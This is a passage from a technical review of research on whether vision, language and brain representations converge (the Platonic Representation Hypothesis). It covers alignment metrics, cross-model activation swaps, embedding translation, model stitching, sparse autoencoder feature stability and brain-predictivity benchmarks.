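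The trend with language model ability also depended on the number of neighbours. In the collection of a million, stronger language models no longer had a clear advantage at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* was 1% of the collection.

### Has the trend stopped?

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items, evaluating 55 models in all. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models stronger than the best 2024 model did not lie on the lines fitted to the older ones. Their overlap with DINOv2 had levelled off, and the old lines predicted it less accurately than the newer models' average did. Excluding models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not change the result.

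The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text. The old trend line explained 30% of the variation among newer models for HellaSwag and 49% for a test of predicting Wikipedia text. Koepke and colleagues put more weight on the reasoning tests because many recent models score close to the maximum on these two. That choice is debatable, since a model can become much better at logic puzzles without learning more about what the world looks like, in which case its overlap with a vision model needn't rise.

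The vision models in this comparison were also no newer than those in the original one. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement depends on the capacity of both models, so agreement might stop rising as language models improve because the vision models are too limited. Agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody has yet scaled vision and language models together. The result rules out the simple forecast that better language models will always agree more with existing vision models.

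### What the models share

To find out what kind of structure vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and had Google's Gemini write detailed captions. Their standard was the agreement between two vision models, which shows how much agreement is realistic for models given the same pictures.

The match between vision and language reached 83–92% of that standard by CKA, but only 51–58% by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the order of all the distances. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which items vary most, which are the ones the models agree on. When the researchers kept only the three largest directions in each model, RSA was 0.75, and adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. The smaller directions weren't just noise, because adding them barely changed the agreement between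 two vision models or between two language models.

Longer captions increased the overlap between vision and language models up to about 100–250 words, then made little difference. This extends the caption experiment of Huh and colleagues, who found that overlap rose with caption length. Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues attribute the rest to how the models organise information, and compare them to animals with different *Umwelten* (perceptual worlds).

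One of their results does not fit well with the claim that the disagreement is mostly about fine detail. When they compared distances only within each category, the match reached 77–85% of the standard. For distances between category averages, the RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So, relative to how well vision models match each other, agreement was not clearly worse within categories than between them. The match was poor when all the distances were ranked together.

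They also tested pictures with many captions and captions with many pictures. The overlap fell as they added more captions or pictures, even when they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. They treat this as a weakness of the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree. Most real pictures can be described in many ways, so this weakness will affect most real collections.

### Relationships without distances

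CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. mKNN uses only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA uses all items and their distances. If only CKA loses its trend after calibration, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of these two differences.

They needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree. It is built by joining the two closest items, then repeatedly adding the shortest link that connects two separate groups, until everything is connected. In the earlier example, model A places dog, wolf, cat, car and truck on a line at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 12. Its tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, car to truck, and finally cat to car. Model B, with positions 0, 1, 3, 30 and 50, has the same four links although several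 distances are very different. The overlap of two trees is the share of links they have in common.

On the original 1,024 items, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would produce. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. You et al. concluded that relationships converge across the whole collection as well as locally.

They then required the distances to match too. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

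$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models. Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01. They weighted shared neighbours in the same way.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
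|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, so these figures alone prove little. The trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Larger models shared more neighbours and links, but there was much less sign that they were coming to agree on the distances. The group found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models, and when they used a distance measure that accounts for the local shape of the data.

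The neighbour and tree scores were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968). This could mean that local and global relationships converge together, or that the two measures largely capture the same thing.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from applying different tests to the same models. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on their order, and models that agree on the order must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. But having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee having the same tree, or vice versa, so the tests form a branching structure called a lattice, with agreement on all distances at the top. Shi and colleagues call their proposal the *Lattice Representation Hypothesis*.

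Shi and colleagues first examined the spanning trees. The tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-item example, three of the four links are of this kind, and only the link between cat and car connects separate groups. Across the pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN at *k* = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the researchers could not establish that this number grows with model size. These results remove most of the support that spanning trees gave to global convergence, but they don't show that global convergence is false.

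Shi and colleagues then looked at the effect of enlarging the collection. mKNN falls when an item is among another's *k* nearest neighbours in one model but not in the other. If the collection grows while *k* stays the same, the *k* nearest neighbours are closer to the item, and smaller disagreements between the models are enough to change which items are among them. In an experiment with up to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median overlap at *k* = 10 between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4% of each other when the neighbours made up the same share of the collection. They conclude that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale.

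Koepke and colleagues also hold that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so the two groups broadly agree about what happens. But overlap fell at different rates for different pairs of models. Each doubling of the collection multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for a vision model paired with a language model, 0.86 for two vision models, and 0.99 for language models that differed only in their random starting point. Chance alone would give 0.5. If the measure were the only cause of the fall, all these pairs should have lost overlap at the same rate, so vision and language models do agree less about close neighbours than models of the same kind do.

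### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues also questioned how calibration treats CKA. For a given pair of layers, they give its exact average under shuffling:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_0=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

The participation ratio (PR) is a layer's effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and *d* if the variation is spread evenly over *d* directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold is close to the highest chance level of any layer. A single layer with many effective dimensions can therefore raise the threshold for the whole network, even if a different layer produced the best score.

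For four families of language models, the table gives the correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the group instead compared layers chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

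This is a good reason to doubt that calibration has refuted global convergence, but it is weak evidence that convergence is happening. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so even a perfect trend would appear by chance one time in six. Some of the group's predictions also failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia, but it did not. They also expected that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but doing so reversed the trend.

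More troublingly, even the neighbour trend that survived calibration can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before measuring distances, because transformers often have a few very large ones, and this may well be sensible. With that step, BLOOMZ models showed a positive trend with size at their middle layers in both CKA and mKNN. Without it, the correlations with size became −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for mKNN.

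Shi and colleagues also tested a way to reconcile the findings. In their simplified theory, learners differ only in how they convert a shared order into distances. If real vision and language models were like this, a single curve relating one model's distances to the other's should explain most of the mismatch. The best such curve explained only about 0.1% more of it than a straight line did, so the models differ in which pairs of items they represent as more alike, not just in how they scale the distances.

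### What the groups accept and where they differ

None of the groups disputes that separately trained vision and language models agree on which items are neighbours far more than expected by chance. They also accept that an agreement score means little unless we know the score expected by chance and the share of the collection counted as neighbours. Nobody has shown that the models agree on all distances. Huh and colleagues described their models as similar but not the same, so the later results are mainly evidence against reading their hypothesis as a claim of nearly complete convergence.

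Researchers still disagree about whether vision and language models converge on anything beyond which items are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that they do, You and colleagues think the models also converge on relationships across the whole collection, and Shi and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. Shi and colleagues' position seems the most reasonable, given how easily the trends change with the choice of layers and the treatment of extreme values.

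The other disagreement is about what the missing detail means. Koepke and colleagues take it to show that pictures and text lead to different ways of organising the world. Someone who expects convergence could reply that current models are too limited, and that they will agree on finer distinctions as they improve. A test would have to scale vision and language models together, use millions of pictures with detailed captions, and choose which layers to compare in advance. If overlap at *k* = 10 rose steadily with ability under those conditions, the case for full convergence would be much stronger. That result still wouldn't show that the world alone causes the convergence, since people took the pictures and wrote the captions.

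## Can one model use another model's representations?

Two models can arrange the same items in much the same way even if neither can use the other's activations. Similarity scores compare the arrangements, but they don't show whether one model could compute anything with another model's activations. Several groups have tested this by translating activations from one model to another or inserting them directly.

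### Replacing Germany with France

When a language model continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", its early and middle layers seem to build a state at the word "Germany" that identifies the subject. Later layers then use that state like a key to retrieve the answer from the model's weights. In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether one model's key would work in another for simple facts like this.

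They first record the donor model's activation z_A at the word "France". They then convert it into the recipient's coordinates:

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+sR(z_A-\mu_A)$$

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average keys of the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation, and s is a single number that sets the scale. Finally, they give the recipient the prompt about Germany, replace its activation at "Germany" with the converted one, and let the later layers run. The swap succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

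To find the rotation, the researchers collect both models' keys for the same subjects, subtract the averages, and put the keys in the columns of two matrices, Z_A and Z_B. A standard formula gives the rotation that brings the donor's keys as close as possible to the recipient's:

$$Z_BZ_A^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad R=UV^{\top},\qquad s=\frac{\lVert Z_B\rVert_F}{\lVert Z_A\rVert_F}$$

This takes fewer than 5,000 facts and no gradual training. A rotation between spaces of equal size preserves distances, so it could not correct the key if France had a different position relative to other subjects in the donor's space.

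The group tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, using subjects they had not used to fit the rotation. Success rates ranged from 34% to 46%, with a median of 41%. For comparison, they replaced the recipient's "Germany" state with its own "France" state, which needs no translation. That worked only 55% of the time, so much of the failure comes from the swap itself. Controls such as random rotations and rotations fitted to wrongly paired keys succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

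More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and skew the space, did better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. With its output rescaled, it did better in four and worse in three. A small trained network did better in one and worse in 11. These maps can overfit a few thousand examples more easily, so their poor results don't prove that the models differ only by a rotation.

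Rotations could also be chained, and going from model A to C through B kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. Using only 256 dimensions per model kept 74%, which suggests that the models share a fairly small part of their activation spaces. In another test, with donor keys, recipients answered 18% of the questions about facts they had stored but could not recall by themselves. In those cases, the recipient's own key was poor.

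"Paris" comes from the recipient's weights, so the swap transfers a way of identifying France rather than the fact about its capital. The main test covers only facts that both models already recall, in 16 simple relations such as capitals and authors. All the models are base models, with no further training as assistants, and have between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. They learned from similar text. If shared data produces agreement, as Kulveit suggests, we should most expect it for well-known countries and books. The experiment gives little evidence about concepts that one model has and the other lacks.

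### Other languages and pictures

Comparing models trained on different languages is a partial test of whether their representations agree because of shared training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between the representations of models that had each learned a single language. With rotation, the nearest representation in the other model was the correct match 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. This makes it less likely that the agreement depends on seeing the same sentences. But people write about many of the same things in English and French, and the test matched representations without testing whether one model could use another's.

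Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether one model can use another's representations, and looked at more effects than a single answer. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer's activation space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also increase the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". If one model's direction for "dog" has the same side effects in another model, the two models probably relate the word to others in similar ways.

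Rotations fitted on 6,000 words were tested on 300 others. In late layers, the side effects of a rotated direction correlated at 0.72 with those of the recipient model's own direction. The best linear map, which could also stretch and skew, reached 0.78. The similarity between language models' representations therefore extends well beyond which country a prompt mentions.

Agreement with vision models was weaker. Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers trained on photographs and 1,000 category labels, without any text. A rotated direction from a language model raised the classifier's score for the intended category by 3.1 units on a logarithmic scale, or about a twentyfold increase in its odds. The classifier's own direction raised it by 13.5 units. When a classifier's direction was rotated for use in a language model, it had about 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction.

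About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. This fits what Koepke and colleagues found, that vision and language models share broad categories more than fine detail. Vision models trained without labels did not show this kind of agreement with language models, although their activations did resemble each other. Human-chosen labels may therefore partly explain why the classifiers could use directions from text.

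The training objective may matter as much as size. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that separately trained networks of the same type learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. Two captions of one photograph would meet this condition, but two passages from one document often describe different things. Next-word prediction learns from pairs of passages, and it needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same alignment with vision. So how quickly models converge depends on their training objective.

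### Do networks learn the same neurons?

Two days after the Stanford result, the AI researcher Andrew Trask drew much larger conclusions from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). He wrote that networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. He also argued that mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain how a network's internal parts work, is "probably solvable". He reasoned that if researchers can move a concept between networks, concepts must be stable and organised enough to manage.

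The need for a rotation counts against the claim about neurons, because if the models had the same neurons in a different order, reordering them would be enough. Suppose model A has one neuron for dogs and another for trucks, so that it represents a dog as (1, 0) and a truck as (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives model B, where a dog is (0.71, 0.71) and a truck is (−0.71, 0.71). The two points are as far apart as before, but B's second neuron responds equally to dogs and trucks, so the labels for A's neurons would not fit B's.

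Earlier comparisons of networks trained from different random starting points also found that individual neurons rarely match one to one, as Murphy and Brostow note. But Koepke and colleagues cite work in which vision models with different designs had some units for the same visual concepts. The Stanford experiment doesn't show that such matches are common.

Trask also imagines companies discovering that 99.99% of the neurons they train are duplicates. Nobody has measured such a figure, and a borrowed key in the Stanford experiment worked only about three-quarters as often as the recipient's own. He says the agreement persists even when networks train on images, but swaps between those networks have so far been much less effective.

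Trask's argument about interpretability is better than the one about neurons, because it needs only stable concepts. But moving a state doesn't require anyone to understand it. Cheng and colleagues knew their state was about France because they had written "France" in the prompt. An overseer often has to interpret a state whose meaning nobody has supplied. Swapping countries also doesn't show that people could separate a dangerous ability from a useful one, which Trask hopes would follow.

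A weaker version of the argument seems right. If a simple map links two models, researchers who have described the older one could reuse some of that work on the newer one. They would still have to describe the older model, and the map would help least with whatever only the newer model had learned.

### Translation without matched examples

All these rotations were fitted to matched examples, such as both models' states for "France". *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no matched examples. It works with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce to summarise whole passages for uses such as search. Its method, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from each of two models, but the two sets come from different passages and nothing indicates which passages are similar.

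A translator network converts embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. Other networks are trained to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, while the translator is trained to make this difficult. This training alone would only make the translations look realistic as a group, so passages about dogs could end up where passages about trucks should be. The translator is therefore also trained to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to keep the embeddings of similar passages similar.

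The researchers tested the method on new passages, in batches of 8,192. For models built on different base networks, the real embedding nearest to a translation was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the nearest embedding was almost never the correct one. For one pair of models, removing either the there-and-back requirement or the similarity requirement reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

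An existing method for reconstructing text, applied to translated embeddings of 50 emails, revealed something about the contents of up to 80% of them, as judged by a language model. This is a security problem, because people may assume that a stolen database of embeddings is unreadable. It is also good evidence that the two models' embeddings share structure, because the translator could only have found the correspondence from the shapes of the two collections of embeddings.

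The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, whose training included images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, 50,000 embeddings from the source model gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave 1%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

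Their conclusion, which they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is narrower than the original in one respect, because it covers only networks with the same training objective and kind of input. Koepke and colleagues also caution that successes in unsupervised translation come from restricted settings.

### When connected models work for the wrong reason

Model stitching is an older way to test whether networks are compatible. Researchers freeze the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), then train a small layer to connect them. If the combination performs as well as the receiver does on its own, they usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

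Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of ten colours and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They connected the colour network to the digit network and trained the connecting layer to turn each colour into a digit. The digit network had been 99% accurate on digits, and the combined network was 100% accurate on colours. The usual standard would count the two networks as compatible, although the colour patches contained no digits.

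Even random numbers passed the test. The researchers generated a random point for each class, added some noise around it, and fed the results into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy reached 100% at the later layers. They also joined an image classifier to a birdsong classifier. When they connected the two just before the last layer, the combined network sorted pictures into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network was 78% accurate on its own task.

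Smith and colleagues think this works because the representations form well-separated clusters, so the connecting layer can learn to map each of the sender's clusters to any of the receiver's. They stitched a digit network to itself so that it would call every 7 an 8, and this worked well, especially in the later layers.

Similar geometry makes stitching easier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two models' kernels gives an upper bound on the error after stitching. But successful stitching does not imply similar geometry, because the colour and birdsong experiments show that stitching can succeed without any shared information.

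The Stanford experiment is less open to this objection. Smith and colleagues trained their connecting layer on examples of every class with the correct outputs, whereas the Stanford rotation had to work for subjects that weren't used to fit it. A rotation fitted to wrongly paired keys failed, but a stitching layer can learn arbitrary pairings. Still, a successful swap doesn't establish that both models hold the same information about France, because the recipient may need only enough to tell France from other subjects.

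One response is to make the test stricter. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to ignoring each model's invariances, the changes to an input that leave its representation the same. For example, changing a red 3 to a red 8 should affect the response of a digit network but not a colour network. Accounting for such differences exposed incompatibilities that ordinary stitching had missed.

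### Do the same features reappear?

Overseers usually want individual features they can label, and they often look for them with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a learned dictionary of features. If the features are properties of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they often learned different features. They matched the features in each pair as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if both the direction used to detect it and the direction used to write it back had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's. Autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features.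 Those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared 30%.

The share of features that appeared in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained, and with nine on the small model it was still about 35%. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An overseer who finds no feature for a concept therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because another run might have produced one.

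A later study suggests that the important features are more repeatable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because GPT-2 is much smaller, the dictionary had about 16,000 features, and the test for a match was easier to pass.

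The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, apparently along different axes. A new dictionary built from the most repeatable features across several runs reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

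Different models can have similar representations that are rotated relative to each other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting weights. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. After a rotation fitted on one batch of activations, the autoencoder did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. This supports the modest version of Trask's argument, since one dictionary could serve several models.

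McCann also reports that the directions in different copies' dictionaries matched closely even before rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that the rotation between copies looks completely random. In 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated direction's best match among 16,000 others would usually have a similarity of only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, which could explain the close matches. Paulo and Belrose suspected this problem in an earlier comparison of features between layers. The reconstruction test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on these matches.

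Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, and all nine copies have the same architecture. McCann lists models with more than 10 billion parameters as the main remaining test. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that found corresponding features in language models with different architectures. However, finding some matches doesn't show what share of a dictionary would transfer.

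## Do models grow more like the brain as they improve?

Artificial networks may agree with each other mainly because they share data, architectures and training methods. The brain is a more independent comparison, because it evolved and learns from a continuous stream of sights and sounds instead of a collection of photographs. Huh and colleagues cited similarities between networks and the visual cortex in support of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, models should become more like the brain as they improve.

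Most of the evidence concerns how people and macaque monkeys recognise objects. Signals from the eyes pass through areas called V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple properties such as the angle of an edge, while researchers can tell from activity in IT which kind of object the animal is looking at.

### How a network predicts a neuron

Many researchers use Brain-Score, a public benchmark described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). Experimenters show the same images to a monkey and a network, and record how strongly the monkey's neurons fire between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appears. They fit a linear map from the activations in one layer of the network to the neurons' firing, using 90% of the images, and test it on the other 10%. They do this ten times, holding back different images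 each time, and usually report the result for the layer that predicts best.

Researchers then correct the score for noise in the recordings. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) divides the raw correlation *r* between predicted and recorded responses by a measure of how repeatable they are:

$$\mathrm{EV}=100\times\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_{\mathrm{pred}}\,\rho_{\mathrm{rec}}}}\right)^2$$

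EV is the percentage of variance explained, and each ρ is a split-half reliability, the correlation between two halves of the repeated measurements. Suppose *r* is 0.56, the neuron's reliability is 0.64 and the prediction is perfectly repeatable. The divisor is 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.70 and the network explains 49% of the variance. Without the correction, the figure would be 31%, so the result depends heavily on the reliability estimate.

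The answer also depends on how flexible the map from network to brain is. Matching each recorded neuron to one neuron in the network is very strict. A linear map can combine many neurons, which improves the predictions but makes it harder to tell a network that works like the brain from one that doesn't. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding out what kind of map converts one animal's responses into another's, then allowing a network the same kind of map and nothing more flexible.

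### Better classifiers, up to a point

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues compared a wide range of networks and found that those better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount that in the same work a network trained only to classify objects matched IT more closely than one trained directly to predict the neurons. Many neuroscientists concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT, and hoped that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers.

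For a few years, models did grow more like the brain as they improved. On Brain-Score, their fit to inferior temporal (IT) cortex improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. At that point, the best of them explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, Linsley and colleagues found that the best fit fell as accuracy rose.

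They found the same reversal with recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. This comparison covered hundreds of publicly available networks, of which 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were both associated with a better fit. None of the design choices they examined explained the differences among the more accurate networks.

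Publicly available networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 models from scratch, varying the size of the model and the number of images. They compared the models with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with behaviour, measured by whether a model confused the same objects as primates did. They then fitted a curve to each kind of score, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

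$$S_{\mathrm{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\mathrm{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Putting three amounts of computation into these formulas gives the following scores.

| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation adds 0.09 to the neural score and the next adds 0.05. On Gokce and Schrimpf's curves, the score never passes 0.48, however much computation goes into training. The behavioural score has no such limit, but it rises so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations. They warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Models that learned without labels showed the same pattern.

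The neural limit of 0.48 is based on a correlation, so it isn't the share of variance that the models explain. Its match with Linsley and colleagues' figure of about half is therefore partly a coincidence. Both figures may also be too high, since Maier and colleagues found that common methods underestimate the noise ceiling. Learning accounts for only part of the fit, because convolutional networks, whose design resembles the early visual system in some ways, had fairly high neural scores before any training.

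The two groups report opposite trends in behaviour, but they measured different things. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, then compared these with the parts that most affected a network's decision. Agreement fell sharply among the most accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks. A network can confuse the same objects that people confuse while using different evidence to recognise them.

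When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks' fit to IT also improved. The decline therefore depends on what developers train networks to do, and is not an inevitable result of making them more accurate. One would expect this from Kulveit's hypothesis about shared pressures.

Networks that score equally well at predicting brain activity may still differ importantly. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* that a score doesn't show which dimensions of the brain's response a network has captured. In October 2026, a Harvard group used several leading networks to design images meant to make a chosen neuron in a monkey fire at each of 11 rates, some far outside its usual range. The experiment exposed differences between networks that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, according to the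 Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026).

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, recommends a similar approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). He and others generate images on which the models disagree, such as a digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and check which model's answer matches people's. The models rarely disagree on ordinary photographs, so a high score on such photographs is fairly weak evidence that a network works like the brain.

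### Predicting the network from the brain

Ordinary predictivity does not measure what a network contains that the brain lacks. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto therefore reversed the test in *Reverse Predictivity*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. They recorded from IT in macaques and used the recordings to predict the activity of each unit in a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images were 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings.

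Networks that explained about half of the variance in inferior temporal cortex (IT) often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the predictions were about equally good in both directions, so noisy recordings are less likely to have caused the asymmetry between networks and IT.

The term "biologically inaccessible" may be too strong for the unpredicted part of the network, because researchers can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT. A property prominent in a network could be present in IT but too weak to detect in the sample. Recordings sampled in the same way from two monkeys would still predict each other equally well.

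*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the brain's response to natural scenes is spread over thousands of dimensions, with less and less variance in each. After aligning different people's responses, the researchers found that people share these dimensions, including many that earlier methods had missed. The visual cortex may therefore contain some of the features that seem unique to a network.

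In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, an earlier version of the work, Muzellec and Kar (2025) reported that the units best predicted from IT gave more accurate predictions of how well people and macaques tell objects apart than the worst-predicted units did. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which mislead a network but are barely visible to people, were also easier to predict from the brain. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) takes this as support for one explanation of the private units, which is that many of them encode fragile properties of the training images that don't help with new ones.

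Researchers can combine the two directions into a single score by taking their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{BPI}=\frac{2R_{\mathrm{fwd}}R_{\mathrm{rev}}}{R_{\mathrm{fwd}}+R_{\mathrm{rev}}}$$

R_fwd and R_rev are the percentages of variance explained in the forward and reverse directions. A network that explains 50% of the variance in the brain's activity scores 17 if the brain explains only 10% of the variance in the network's activity, while a network with 30% in both directions scores 30. To get a high score, a developer would have to remove or change the private units.

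### A small core that many networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, also predicted networks from brains, but to find out which parts of a network could be predicted from brain activity. They took trained networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or task, and split each layer's activity into independent dimensions, more than 200,000 in all. They scored each dimension on universality, which is how well it could be predicted from the other networks, and on brain similarity, which is how well it could be predicted from eight people's fMRI responses. Both scores were based on 872 photographs that all eight people had seen.

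Most dimensions scored near zero both on similarity to the brain and on how widely different networks shared them. A few scored high on both, and the two scores rose together, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.68. This pattern held across architectures and across tasks as different as naming objects and solving jigsaw puzzles. Almost no dimensions were similar to the brain but specific to one kind of network.

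This pattern could have arisen because the dimensions along which the images vary most are easier to predict from anything. Allowing for this lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40, so it explains much of the relationship but not all. Untrained networks also had dimensions in common, but these were much less similar to the brain. In the later layers of trained networks, the universal dimensions grouped pictures by subject, such as food, sports or animals, while the least universal ones did not.

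When Chen and Bonner kept only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions, its match with the brain, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), stayed the same or improved slightly. This is good evidence for a core that brains and many networks share. The world alone may not determine that core, because the main networks learned from similar photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on different collections, such as faces or places, still shared some dimensions, and those were again the most brain-like. Chen and Bonner also caution that universality depends on which networks are compared. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, that count would become a universal dimension without resembling anything important in the brain.

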